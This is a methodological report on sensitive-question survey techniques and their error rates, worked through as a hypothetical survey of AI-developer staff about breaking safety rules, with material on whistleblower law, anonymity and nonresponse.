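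### The pull towards 50%

The crosswise model deals with the fear of saying yes by replacing "yes" and "no" with "same" and "different". But these answers mean little to a respondent who hasn't followed the instructions, and Sayed and colleagues suggest that this encourages careless answering.

Suppose that a share g of respondents pick an answer at random, and that everyone else answers correctly. Then

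same rate = (1 − g) × [h × prevalence + (1 − h) × (1 − prevalence)] + g × 1/2

The crosswise formula turns the careful respondents' answers into the true prevalence. Half of the random respondents say "same", and for them the formula gives (1/2 + h − 1)/(2h − 1), which is 1/2 whatever h is. The overall estimate is the average of the two groups, weighted by size:

estimate = (1 − g) × prevalence + g × 1/2

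If 15% of respondents answer at random, the survey still correctly estimates 50% for a behaviour that half the population has engaged in. A true prevalence of 80% is estimated at 75.5%, which is a tolerable error. But a true prevalence of 2% is estimated at 9.2%, and a breach that nobody has committed is estimated at 7.5%. The equation no longer contains h, so choosing a rarer or more common harmless fact doesn't reduce this bias.

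Random answers to a direct question have the same effect, because people who click at random say yes half the time. In practice, the effect is smaller for direct questions because they are easy to answer.

### Asking about things that nobody has done

Researchers can detect false positives without any records by adding a placebo item, a question about something that is true of almost no respondent. Höglinger and Diekmann asked 1,685 members of a German online panel whether they had ever received a donated organ and whether they had ever had Chagas disease, a parasitic infection that is extremely rare in Germany. When asked directly, none of 548 people reported a donated organ and 2 of 547 reported Chagas disease. The crosswise estimates were 8% for donated organs and 5% for Chagas disease.

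In the same survey, the crosswise model's estimate of excessive drinking was 12 percentage points higher than the direct question's. Without the placebo items, this difference would have looked like a success. Höglinger and Diekmann also asked about a school qualification that respondents had reported earlier. The crosswise model wrongly counted 7% of those who had the qualification as lacking it, but its overall estimate was about right because other errors cancelled these.

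Wolter and Diekmann ran a larger test, reported in *False Positives and the "More-is-Better" Assumption in Sensitive Question Research*. They surveyed 2,607 students at the University of Mainz and 3,203 members of a Swiss online panel, and added dengue fever to the two earlier placebo items. Across both surveys, the average crosswise estimate for things that practically nobody had experienced was 10.7%, with a standard error of about 1 point.

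Carelessness caused some of the errors. In the Swiss survey, 58% of the crosswise group spent less than 30 seconds on the instructions, and those who hurried produced more false positives. The harmless questions also caused errors. The researchers used official statistics or mathematical regularities to work out how often the answer should be yes, but respondents' actual answers sometimes differed. About 84.5% of Swiss respondents should have had a mother whose house number began with a digit from 1 to 6, but only 65% said so when asked directly. If 65% was the real figure and nobody had the sensitive trait, a crosswise formula that assumed 84.5% would give an estimate of 28% for the trait.

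When Wolter and Diekmann recalculated the estimates using the measured rates, the students' false positives were no longer significantly different from zero. The Swiss false positives shrank but didn't vanish. So researchers should measure how common the harmless fact is in a separate group instead of relying on a theoretical figure, though a small developer has few respondents to spare for this.

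The item count technique did better. Its average over the placebo items did not differ significantly from zero in either survey, although it estimated that 9.6% of Swiss respondents had received an organ. But Wolter and Diekmann also cite a study by Riambau and Ostwald (2020) in which the same technique implied that 12% of respondents had been invited to dinner with the prime minister of Singapore.

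A developer's survey could include a placebo question about putting confidential data into a made-up AI tool. An estimate well above zero would show that the method was counting innocent people as rule-breakers. But if 400 employees answered by the crosswise model with h = 1/4, the placebo estimate would have a standard error of 4.3 points. Even a false positive rate of 8%, as large as the one for donated organs, would be less than two standard errors from zero. In a survey of this size, a placebo estimate near zero would therefore be only weak evidence that the method produces few false positives.

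### What the extended crosswise model can catch

In the extended crosswise model, the share answering "same" in one half of the sample should equal the share answering "different" in the other. If 10% of staff broke the rule, and h is 1/4 in the first half and 3/4 in the second, both shares should be 70%.

Now suppose that 10% of staff always choose "different" because it feels safer. "Same" falls to 63% in the first half, and "different" rises to 73% in the second. The 10-point gap equals the share of people who ignored the question. In the doping surveys of elite athletes, Sayed and colleagues estimate that between 9% and 13% of respondents answered this way.

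Random answers can't be detected this way. If 10% of staff click at random instead, 68% of the first half say "same" and 68% of the second half say "different". The two figures still match, although the estimate has risen from 10% to 14%. *Controlling social desirability bias* (Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch, 2020) surveyed German students about prejudice against Muslims. The extended model fitted the answers well and gave a higher estimate than a direct question. The good fit is evidence against a general preference for one answer, but careless students may still have raised the estimate.

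### Is the crosswise model's success an illusion?

Many studies have found that the crosswise model gives higher estimates of disapproved behaviour than a direct question. The sociologists Walzenbach and Hinz (2023) argue in *Puzzling Answers to Crosswise Questions* that the higher estimates are not evidence of more honest answers, because almost all those studies asked about things that fewer than half of people do. Both honest and random answers would raise the estimate for such behaviour.

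They propose testing the crosswise model on behaviour for which more honest answers and random answers would move the estimate in opposite directions. Giving blood is admirable but uncommon, so people who want to look good exaggerate it. More honesty should lower the estimate, while random answers should raise it towards 50%. Jaywalking is disapproved of but common, so more honesty should raise the estimate and random answers should lower it. In an earlier paper, *Pouring water into wine* (Walzenbach and Hinz, 2019), the crosswise estimate for giving blood was higher than the estimate from direct questioning. This favours the critics, although the paper did not report a significance test for the difference.

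The 2023 study covers five experiments in the German town of Konstanz, on voting, giving blood, littering, keeping too much change and jaywalking. The researchers could not verify in any of them that the crosswise model had reduced social desirability bias. They conclude that the model doesn't work in surveys of the general population.

Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch (2022) applied the critics' test more fully in *More than random responding*. They asked 6,504 German adults about eight kinds of behaviour, two in each of four groups: approved and common, approved and uncommon, disapproved and common, and disapproved and uncommon. The last two columns of the table show which way the crosswise estimate should differ from the direct one under each explanation.

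| Behaviour | Direct question | Extended crosswise | If people are more honest | If many answer at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept a borrowed item | 39.3% | 48.0% | Higher | Higher |
| Dumped rubbish illegally | 21.5% | 27.6% | Higher | Higher |
| Sometimes lies | 71.4% | 67.4% | Higher | Lower |
| Kept too much change | 58.8% | 63.8% | Higher | Lower |
| Stepped in against violence | 40.3% | 30.0% | Lower | Higher |
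| Volunteers in the social sector | 32.8% | 25.5% | Lower | Higher |
| Voted in the last election | 84.0% | 76.4% | Lower | Lower |
| Has regular medical check-ups | 70.3% | 59.5% | Lower | Lower |

The estimates for stepping in against violence and for volunteering are the best evidence for the defenders. They moved away from 50%, by about 10 and 7 points, which random answers can't cause, and chance is unlikely to explain either change. The results for lying and keeping change are less helpful, since they moved in opposite directions and neither difference was significant. The extended model also failed its own check for three of the eight behaviours, all three common, because too many people chose "exactly one statement is true".

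Another weakness of the study is that 12.7% of the people assigned to the crosswise version abandoned the survey, compared with 1.9% of those asked directly. Everyone in the crosswise version had to read a detailed explanation and answer four comprehension questions. Some people who would have clicked at random had probably left by the end.

Meisters and colleagues also object to some of the evidence against the crosswise model. They argue that asking about a disease that nobody has may make the survey seem pointless and so encourage careless answers. This objection has some force for Chagas disease, but it would apply less to an invented AI tool that sounds real. They also suggest that some cheats in cheating experiments may have persuaded themselves that they were honest. That could explain why cheats deny cheating, but not why the model counted honest players as cheats in the dice games.

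I think both sides are partly right. Random answers add little to an estimate for something that 30% of people do, and a real gain in honesty could easily outweigh that error, but they can overwhelm the estimate for a rare breach. Meisters and colleagues did not study rare behaviour, and they acknowledge that they can't rule out a small share of random answers. Their results are therefore good evidence that the crosswise model can make people more honest about fairly common behaviour, but not that it can measure how many engineers ran a dangerous model without its safeguards.

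### Correcting for careless answers

If researchers knew the share of random answers, g, they could remove the bias by rearranging the formula:

corrected prevalence = (estimate − g/2)/(1 − g)

A crosswise estimate of 14% is corrected to 12.1% if g, the share of respondents who answer at random, is 5%. The corrected figure is 10% if g is 10%, and 5% if g is 20%. Sayed and colleagues point out that several corrections use this estimator and differ only in how they find g.

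The simplest way to correct for random answers is to ask people whether they answered at random. *Sensitive Question Techniques and Careless Responding* (Schnapp, 2019) tried this in a survey of 103 people. The method relies on careless respondents to answer an extra question carefully and admit something mildly embarrassing. In the Swiss survey, fewer than 5% admitted answering any placebo item at random, although two-thirds had rushed through the crosswise questions, and the correction barely reduced the false positives.

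*A Bias-Corrected Estimator for the Crosswise Model with Inattentive Respondents* (Atsusaka and Stevenson, 2020) instead adds an anchor question, a second crosswise question about something sensitive whose prevalence is already known. For example, the anchor for a question about bribing a traffic officer might ask about paying a bribe to get to the top of a transplant waiting list. If practically nobody has done that, any estimate above zero comes from random answers, and g is twice the estimate.

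The correction assumes that inattentive people pick each answer half the time, that as many people are inattentive on the anchor as on the main question, and that rule-breakers are as attentive as everyone else. The second assumption could fail if engineers answered a question about an invented tool carefully and then answered the next question, about safety reviews, at random.

The anchor adds noise too, because it is also a crosswise question. For 400 employees with a true prevalence of 10% and a g of 10%, the estimate of g would have a standard error of about 9 points. The corrected prevalence would have a standard error of about 6.5 points, compared with 4.6 for an ordinary crosswise survey that everyone answered carefully.

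Sayed and colleagues found a more precise way to estimate g, using two statements to which they knew the answers. The first was a harmless control statement, "I am a licensed/accredited athlete". For the second, the athletes memorised one of five numbers as usual, but then either all five numbers reappeared or none did. The researchers could therefore see whether each person had answered correctly. Someone who clicks at random is right half the time, so g should be twice the share of wrong answers. With 400 employees and a g of 10%, the estimate's standard error would be only about 2 percentage points.

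Some athletes didn't know they were accredited, because their sports association had arranged it. Between 13% and 20% gave the wrong answer. If all the wrong answers had come from people answering at random, 25% to 39% of athletes would have been doing so. To separate the careless from the misinformed, the researchers compared doping estimates with and without the athletes who got the control question wrong, which gave values of g between 1% and 23%. They then gave less weight to athletes who had finished unusually fast. The table shows the estimated share who had doped in the past year after each successive correction.

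| Survey | Uncorrected | Corrected for always choosing "different" | Also corrected for random answers | Also with less weight on fast answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16.6% | 13.0% | 9.8% | 5.5% |
| B | 37.4% | 35.7% | 30.6% | 28.0% |
| C | 25.1% | 21.3% | 17.6% | 16.1% |
| D | 16.1% | 12.9% | 12.4% | 10.7% |

The corrections reduced the original estimates by between a quarter and two-thirds. Nobody knows whether the corrected figures are closer to the truth, and the lowest, 5.5%, has a 95% interval of 0 to 17.7%. To weight fast respondents, the researchers assumed that the fastest person had a 90% chance of answering at random and that someone with the median time had a 10% chance, although other reasonable values made little difference. For future surveys, they suggest a control question that nobody can get wrong through ignorance, such as whether a picture on the screen shows an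 aeroplane.

None of these corrections deals with lying. Suppose that 10% of staff broke the rule, that half of them answer as if they hadn't, and that 10% of all staff click at random. The uncorrected crosswise estimate is 9.5%, which is close to the true rate only because the two errors nearly cancel. Correcting perfectly for the random answers lowers the estimate to 5%, which accurately reflects what attentive staff reported but is only half the true rate.

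### Would engineers do better?

The staff of an AI developer are used to probability, so they should find the instructions easier than most people do. Some evidence suggests that this helps. According to *More than random responding*, many people failed the comprehension questions in *Can detailed instructions and comprehension checks increase the validity of crosswise model estimates?* (2020), especially those with less education. Detailed instructions and checks can reduce false positives among the highly educated. Two meta-analyses found a larger gap between crosswise and direct answers among more educated respondents, but this is a sign of success only if one assumes that higher estimates are more accurate.

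However, Walzenbach and Hinz report that education and self-reported comprehension usually have inconsistent effects, or none, on the bias in crosswise estimates. In Konstanz, answers did not improve when people had seen the question format in earlier rounds of the survey, although they should have if unfamiliarity were the only problem. The Mainz students rated their understanding at 4.7 out of 5 but still produced false positives, apparently because of the harmless questions. Even the academics surveyed by Jerke and colleagues produced an impossible negative estimate.

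De Schrijver's *Sample Survey on Sensitive Topics* treats understanding and trust as separate requirements for valid answers, and an engineer could easily have one without the other. Understanding can even make answers less accurate. Hoffmann and colleagues doubted that many people would work out during a survey which crosswise answer is less suspicious, but a machine-learning researcher might do it in a few seconds. When h is 1/4, that answer is "same". If all 40 rule-breakers among the 400 employees chose it, 310 people would say "same" instead of 280, and the estimate would be −5% instead of 10%.

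The extended model wouldn't detect this. Rule-breakers in the half with h = 3/4 would see that "different" is now the safer answer and choose it. About 78% of the first half would say "same" and about 78% of the second half would say "different", so the halves would match as they do when everyone is honest.

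## How could such a survey be run inside an AI developer?

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is a nonprofit that helps insiders raise concerns about AI. Its 2026 survey is open to any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta. The core questionnaire takes about five minutes and an optional extension takes another ten. AIWI asks what concerns staff could raise, what stops them from speaking up, how concerns are evaluated and which channels exist for disclosing them.

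None of these topics covers the respondent's own conduct, so an engineer who had switched off a safeguard could answer every question truthfully without mentioning it. The survey therefore can't estimate how common prohibited AI use is, but it is a useful example of how to reach people who are afraid to talk.

AIWI plans to publish a report, but no results seem to have appeared by early December 2026. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, described the first answers to an earlier AIWI survey in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an August 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. About half of respondents had little confidence in their ability to judge risks, and 55% didn't know about a whistleblowing policy that their own company claimed to have. None were confident that the government would understand a whistleblower's report or act on it. Such unanimity suggests that few people had replied,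 and those who answer a whistleblowing charity's survey may be unusually worried about their employer.

### Proving employment without giving a name

A survey with an open link needs a way to exclude outsiders. Suppose 5% of the replies come from outsiders who want to embarrass the company and falsely claim to have broken a rule. If 10% of the staff who reply admit breaking one, the measured rate would be 14.5% (0.95 × 10% + 5%).

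A survey could confirm where respondents work by emailing a link to their work addresses, but few people want their employer's mail server to record that they took a survey about whistleblowing. In 2025 AIWI circulated a separate link for each company through its network, alongside a public call for responses. AIWI can tell from the link where it recruited a respondent, provided that nobody forwards the link.

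For the 2026 survey, AIWI also uses trivia questions that only an insider should be able to answer, looks for contradictory responses, and monitors "metadata on survey completion", yet the same page promises "no metadata collection". AIWI may mean that it doesn't store IP addresses but does track how people move through the questionnaire. That would be a reasonable compromise, but AIWI doesn't explain it, and the staff of AI developers are especially likely to notice the contradiction. Coventry University's ethics board approved the survey's structure and questions, which is some reassurance about how AIWI treats respondents but doesn't prove to them what the server records.

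A safer approach is to check employment first and never connect it to the answers. A survey firm could print one random code for each employee and seal the codes in identical envelopes. Staff would take an envelope from a box, and a mailing house would send envelopes to remote staff without knowing which code each one contained. The survey website would accept each code only once, to stop anyone from answering twice. The firm could count how many staff had replied, but it couldn't match a code to a name. An employee could still give their envelope to someone else, though few would have a reason to.

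The survey only works if the company provides a staff list and allows a box in the office, so who runs it matters a great deal.

### Who should run it?

A developer that surveys its own staff has the full text of its rules and can give staff working time to answer, but it can also dismiss them. AIWI's *AI Companies* quotes one insider who expected official reporting channels to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation". A former insider told AIWI that managers would automatically hear about anyone who took training on internal whistleblowing. Staff who believe this are unlikely to trust an anonymous survey from the same management.

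The company could also withhold an embarrassing result. The Future of Life Institute gave all eight developers it assessed a score of zero on whether they regularly measured how well their reporting systems worked, though this was before OpenAI expanded its whistleblowing policy in January 2026. Companies that don't measure this may be slow to publish more embarrassing results about prohibited AI use by their staff.

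An outside body such as AIWI has no power over respondents and can publish whatever it finds. But it has to recruit through acquaintances and public appeals, so it can't tell who never saw the invitation. It also can't read the confidential rules it would need to ask about. Companies may resist, too. Koch said in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that one AI company, which he didn't name, had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for developers to publish details of their whistleblowing systems. A company would probably object even more to a survey asking its staff to admit breaches.

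The third possibility is for the company to let an outside evaluator run the survey. In September 2026 OpenAI's president signed a White House accord that commits developers to working with an independent auditor or evaluator (Koch et al., 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said that giving evaluators "employee-like access" was a great idea. Such access could naturally include a staff survey.

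Koch and his co-authors object that under a voluntary arrangement, a company "shares only what it wants and hides the rest". As the head of AIWI, Koch has long campaigned for more disclosure, but the objection is fair. An evaluator that publishes bad news may not be invited back. Staff may also remember Korbak's dispute with OpenAI over his contact with METR, which could frighten an employee deciding whether to answer an evaluator's questions, even if they don't know which side is right.

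| Sponsor | Trust among staff | Coverage | Independence | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Weak, because it can dismiss them | The whole staff | None | The employer |
| Outside body without access | Stronger, if staff know it | Volunteers only | High | The outside body |
| Evaluator with consent | Depends on the safeguards | The whole staff | Limited by its need for future access | Depends on the contract |

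The evaluator is the best of the three, but only if the contract sets the terms of publication before anyone has seen the results. The contract might give the company thirty days to point out trade secrets, with no right to change or withhold the figures, and let the evaluator publish even if the company ends the relationship.

California could eventually make a company's consent unnecessary. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft recommendations on mandatory independent verification and on auditors embedded in the companies. If the law required a company to admit an auditor, the auditor would have less reason to please the company, but staff might worry more about what the state would do with their answers.

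### What an employee would worry about

A survey has to look at least as safe to staff as anonymous disclosure does, because many insiders already speak only if they can hide their names. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* describes 30 selected cases of anonymous disclosure between March 2025 and February 2026, 16 of them about AI safety.

Background questions can easily compromise anonymity. If a developer has 400 staff across ten teams, four grades and five starting years, there are 200 possible combinations, with an average of two people in each. Answering all three questions would therefore nearly identify a respondent. The evaluator should ask only for details that the analysis needs, which may be only the respondent's division.

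AIWI tells people on a work laptop or an insecure network to switch, and provides a code they can scan with their phone, which keeps their answers off company equipment. If the phone is on the office network, the company might still see that it visited AIWI's site. Inviting everyone to take a survey helps, because opening the page then reveals nothing about the person who opened it.

Some employees may also wonder whether they are allowed to answer. Technology companies often make staff sign broad confidentiality agreements, according to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* by LawAI, a legal think tank. US trade-secret law gives people immunity if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected crime or other violation of law, but a survey researcher is normally neither an official nor a lawyer. An engineer who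 described in a survey how they got round a safeguard might therefore also breach confidentiality.

California forbids employers to punish staff for disclosing their working conditions, but this protection has an exception for proprietary information and trade secrets (Justia, *2023 California Code*, 2023). A yes or no reveals much less than a written explanation, so the questionnaire should have no comment boxes. The company should also confirm in writing that answering the survey doesn't break any confidentiality agreement.

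A researcher's promise of confidentiality doesn't bind a court. US courts ordered Boston College to hand over interviews with former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland despite such a promise. A regulator investigating a developer, or a lawyer suing one, might want staff's survey answers about missing safeguards.

The best defence against a demand for the survey data is to hold little that would be useful to whoever obtains it. A firm that never stored names, internet addresses or exact times can't hand them over. If the answers were collected using forced response with three coins, a yes would multiply the odds that a respondent had committed a breach by at most 7, even for someone who had the file and had identified every respondent. The firm should also set a date for deleting the individual answers before the survey starts, because destroying them after a lawsuit has begun could be illegal.

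### Does the law protect a confession?

Whistleblower laws protect people who report certain dangers or wrongdoing by others, usually their employer. They give much less protection to someone who admits to breaking a company rule.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), the state is still working out how to implement it. Under the text on FindLaw, a developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" who reports a danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's rules for developers. The employee has to report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate, a list that does not include independent survey researchers.

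The danger must also involve more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Pasting a confidential plan into a chatbot will rarely create a danger that large.

Some breaches could still fall under the law. Large developers must comply with their own published safety frameworks, and LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California law protects any employee who uses the proper channels to report a failure to comply. An engineer who skips a review that the framework requires and then reports it to the attorney general may be reporting the company's violation as well as their own.

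The law would then protect the report, but no clause in it excuses the skipped review. Suppose the company dismisses the engineer, who sues and shows that the report contributed to the decision. According to the text on FindLaw, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the engineer anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. It would point to the skipped review. The engineer could reply that the company knew the review had been skipped only because of the report. Because it is unclear who would win, few people would confess.

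The law's coverage is also uncertain. It protects "covered employees", who are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI notes that this could mean part of the safety team or a large share of the staff. Legislators removed contractors from the protection, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and outside evaluators aren't protected either. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, which is trivial for a large developer, although an employee can also sue for damages.

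US federal law has no general protection for private-sector whistleblowers. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover AI staff who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, a lower bar than California's. The bill was still pending in Congress when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August 2026. A 2019 EU directive protects people who report possible breaches of EU law, and Koch said in his podcast interview that it would cover the AI Act from August 2026. But ticking a box about a company's own rule in an anonymous questionnaire probably doesn't count as such a report.

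Company policies don't fill the gap in legal protection. OpenAI's expanded policy lets staff report violations of the company's Preparedness Framework as safety concerns, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). But AIWI found no binding language that would let staff enforce the promise of no retaliation beyond their existing legal rights. Only the policy's EU appendix requires a person's consent before information about their identity is shared.

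The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI full marks for protecting employees who make honest mistakes in a report, such as wrongly suspecting a colleague. This protection does not cover employees who report breaking a rule themselves, even by accident.

The developer would therefore have to create the protection itself. Before the survey, it could sign a promise not to try to identify respondents and not to discipline anyone for their answers. AIWI warns that internal policies don't create enforceable rights unless they explicitly say so, so the promise should be a contract that staff can enforce, though it would protect them only from their employer.

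An amnesty also has to be compatible with the company's other duties. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A detailed confession in a comment box could trigger that duty and force the company to investigate the person it had promised to leave alone. This is another reason to use only tick boxes in the survey and leave out comment boxes.

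### The 700 who didn't reply

Suppose a developer has 1,000 staff and 300 of them answer the survey. Thirty, or 10%, admit to a breach. Even if all 300 told the truth, the survey contains no information about the other 700. If none of those 700 broke the rule, the true share is 30 out of 1,000, or 3%. If all of them did, it is 730 out of 1,000, or 73%. In general,

lowest possible share = response rate × share of respondents who admit it

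highest possible share = lowest possible share + (1 − response rate)

The gap between the two is the share of staff who didn't reply. At the 21% response rate of the Dutch survey on research misconduct, it would be 79 percentage points. An open-link survey like AIWI's is even worse off, because nobody knows exactly how many people were eligible.

It is very unlikely that all 700 people who didn't reply broke the rule, but to narrow the range, the researcher has to assume something about them. If they were between half and three times as likely to have broken the rule as those who did reply, the true share would be between 6.5% and 24%. That range is much more useful, but the factors of a half and three are guesses. Staff who broke the rule may avoid the survey out of fear, or they may be keen to reply because they resent the ban and want to say that they ignore it.

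The evaluator could avoid such guesses by getting a higher response rate. It could pick 300 staff at random and work hard to get answers from 240 of them. If 10% of the 240 admitted a breach, the possible range for the 300 would be 8% to 28%. Random sampling would add a few points of uncertainty about the other 700 staff, but even with fewer answers, the range would be far narrower than with 300 volunteers out of 1,000.

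Getting 80% of engineers to reply would take a short questionnaire, time to answer during the working day and several reminders. The reminders would have to go to everyone in the sample, because the sealed codes prevent the evaluator from knowing who has replied. People who open the questionnaire but skip the sensitive question also count as missing. If 80% reply and a fifth of them skip that question, its response rate is 64%.

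### One question, in two forms

Suppose a developer has had a rule since June 2026 that nobody may run a "restricted" model with its activity monitoring switched off unless the model safety lead has approved it in writing. In January 2027, an evaluator surveys all 1,000 of the developer's staff, and 800 reply.

The questionnaire should describe only the act. The evaluator would record in the analysis plan which version of which rule the act breaks, so that later policy changes don't affect what the answers mean.

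First, the evaluator has to find out whether the rule was relevant to the respondent's work:

> Between 1 July and 31 December 2026, were you able to start a restricted model yourself?

Suppose 200 of the 800 say yes, and 16 of those have broken the rule. Those 16 are 2% of all respondents but 8% of the people who could have broken it. The second figure is more informative, because hiring more salespeople would lower the first without making anyone more careful.

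The filter also makes the estimate more precise. If half of the 800 answered by forced response and all 400 tossed three coins, the standard error on the 8% would be about 9 percentage points, because the coins would add noise to the answers of the 300 who couldn't have broken the rule. If only the 100 who could have broken it tossed coins, the standard error would be about 5 points.

Next, the evaluator should check whether people know the rule, perhaps with a short quiz where staff mark whether each of several acts, including this one, needs approval, with "not sure" as an option. The company would need better training if the breaches came mostly from people who answered wrongly about this act, but if they came from people who knew the rule, it would have a discipline problem or a rule that gets in the way of the work.

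This is safer than asking "Did you know it was forbidden?", which invites a guilty person to plead ignorance, though someone may have learned the rule only after breaking it. The groups would also be small. If 50 of the 200 failed the quiz and half of those tossed coins, the estimate for them would rest on 25 people. Its standard error would be about 12 percentage points if a fifth of them had broken the rule. A developer of this size could report the quiz results but probably not a separate breach rate for each group.

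The sensitive question would come after the quiz. The computer would randomly give half of the 200 the direct form:

> Between 1 July and 31 December 2026, did you run a restricted model with its activity monitoring switched off, without written approval from the model safety lead?
>
> - Yes
> - No

The other half would get the same question by forced response:

> Toss a real coin three times, where nobody else can see it. Don't write down the result.
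>
> - Three heads: choose A, whatever you have done.
> - Three tails: choose B, whatever you have done.
> - Any other result: answer the question below truthfully.
>
> Between 1 July and 31 December 2026, did you run a restricted model with its activity monitoring switched off, without written approval from the model safety lead?
>
> - A: Yes, or I tossed three heads
> - B: No, or I tossed three tails

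The labels on A and B are meant to make people less likely to refuse to give a forced yes. Forced response is a reasonable choice because it is much more precise than a list for the same number of people. Unlike the crosswise model, it also wrongly counted hardly any honest players as cheaters in the dice games. But randomized response had a high false positive rate in Uganda, which is a reason not to trust it without a check.

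The placebo question about an invented AI tool provides a check. The evaluator would first make sure that no real product had the tool's name, then ask everyone in the survey the question in the same two forms. With 400 people tossing coins for the placebo question, the estimate would have a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so the check would reveal only fairly large problems.

To limit the loss of privacy, only the monitoring question and the placebo should use coins, with separate tosses for each. The evaluator could ask everyone directly about less serious matters, such as using an unapproved coding assistant.

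#### Practise first, then randomize

Before the sensitive questions, everyone should practise with made-up cases, which test whether people understand the instructions without asking them to reveal anything. One case could be "Sam has never run a restricted model and tosses three heads. Which answer should Sam choose?" The correct answer is A, and the website would explain why to anyone who chose B.

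Long instructions make some people quit. In the German study by Meisters and colleagues, far more people quit the crosswise version than the direct one, so the two groups may no longer have been comparable. If everyone practises before the computer assigns them to a form, most of those unwilling to use coins will leave before the groups are formed.

This approach could exaggerate the benefit of the coins, because staff who have just learned about a protective method and then get the direct question may feel exposed and answer less honestly than they otherwise would. The evaluator could reduce this effect by explaining at the start that chance decides who gets which form and that the amnesty covers both.

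#### What to settle in advance

The evaluator should register its analysis plan before collecting any answers. If the company's rules are confidential, it can use a registry that keeps the plan private until publication. The plan should name the main estimate, state how to treat people who skip a question or fail the practice cases, and commit the evaluator to publishing negative estimates as they are. Without such a plan, the evaluator might be tempted to look at the results from both forms and choose the more dramatic or more comforting figure.

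The plan should also describe how little the comparison between the two forms can detect. With 100 people in each group and a true rate of 8%, the forced-response estimate has a standard error of about 5 points. Even if every rule-breaker denied it when asked directly, the expected gap of 8 points could easily be due to chance. If the evaluator pooled answers from four developers of this size, the standard error would halve, and a gap of 8 points would be unlikely to be due to chance. The developers' rules would have to be similar enough for one question to fit all four.

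Finally, the plan needs a minimum group size for reporting, such as 50 respondents, though the exact number is a judgement. This limit alone doesn't keep answers confidential. If the evaluator published results for the whole company and for every division except a team of twelve, anyone could work out that team's result by subtraction. And if all 60 people in a division answered yes to a direct question, publishing the figure of 100% would expose each of them. The evaluator should therefore combine small groups before publishing, and withhold figures close to 100%.

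## What could an estimate show about compliance with safety policies?

Suppose an evaluator takes all these precautions and finds an observed breach rate of 12%. The developer's board will want to know whether 12% of staff really broke the rule, whether compliance is improving, which teams break the rule most, and whether the company is keeping the promises in its safety framework. The survey is much better evidence on some of these questions than on others.

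### What 12% could mean

The formula from the example of the hundred imaginary employees links the observed rate to the true one:

observed rate = (1 − false negative rate) × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

Suppose 2% of staff broke the rule, and the survey counts all of them but also wrongly counts 10% of everyone else as having broken it. The observed rate is then 11.8% (0.02 + 0.10 × 0.98), and about five in six of the people counted did not break the rule.

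Solving the formula for prevalence gives a way to correct an observed rate:

prevalence = (observed rate − false positive rate)/(1 − false negative rate − false positive rate)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. The table applies it to an observed rate of 12%.

| False positive rate | 20% of rule-breakers missed | 40% missed | 60% missed | 80% missed |
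|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15% | 20% | 30% | 60% |
| 5% | 9.3% | 12.7% | 20% | 46.7% |
| 10% | 2.9% | 4% | 6.7% | 20% |

If a survey misses 40% of rule-breakers and its measured rate is 12%, the true rate is 4%, 12.7% or 20%, depending on whether the false positive rate is 10%, 5% or zero. If the board knows neither error rate, it can't tell whether the breach is rare or most staff have committed it.

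The evaluator needs both error rates to estimate how common breaches are, but the false positive rate is more urgent. If it is close to zero, the 12% is a minimum, however many people lied. If it could be as high as 12%, there may have been no breaches.

The correction also becomes unreliable when a method classifies guilty people as guilty only slightly more often than innocent people, because the denominator is then close to zero. With the error rates of randomized response in Uganda, the denominator would be 1 − 0.65 − 0.27 = 0.08, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate would become an error of 12.5 points in the corrected rate.

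Even with good error rates, correcting an estimate adds uncertainty, because the error rates are estimates too. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues give the example of 225 pregnant women and girls in East Africa who took a rapid HIV test. Twelve tested positive, or 5.3%, with a standard error of about 1.5 points. In a separate study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and given one false positive among 32 uninfected people. Correcting for these errors lowered the estimate to 2.4% but raised its standard error to 3.7 points, mostly because 32 people are too few to estimate the false positive rate precisely.

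That test was far more accurate than any survey method in the validation studies. Edwards and colleagues also stress that the error rates must be the same for the people in the main study as for the people on whom researchers measured them. Nobody has measured these rates for an AI developer's staff.

Markhof and colleagues suggest asking the question by several methods and combining the answers in one statistical model, which gives a wider uncertainty interval when the methods disagree. This would be more honest than choosing one method and reporting its narrow interval. But if engineers hide a breach whichever method is used, the estimates may agree closely and all be wrong.

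### Has rule-breaking gone up or down?

A trend looks easier to measure than a level, because a survey that is wrong by the same amount each year might still show the direction of change. This is true as far as it goes. If both error rates stay constant,

observed change = (1 − false negative rate − false positive rate) × true change

So the observed change has the right sign but is too small.

Chance is a bigger obstacle at a company of this size. Suppose the evaluator surveys 400 randomly chosen employees by forced response with three coins, and another 400 a year later. At a prevalence of 10%, each estimate has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so the difference between them has a standard error of √2 × 2.7, or 3.8 points. The estimates must differ by about 7 points (1.96 standard errors) for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The expected change must be about 11 points (2.8 standard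 errors) to give an 80% chance of seeing a difference that large.

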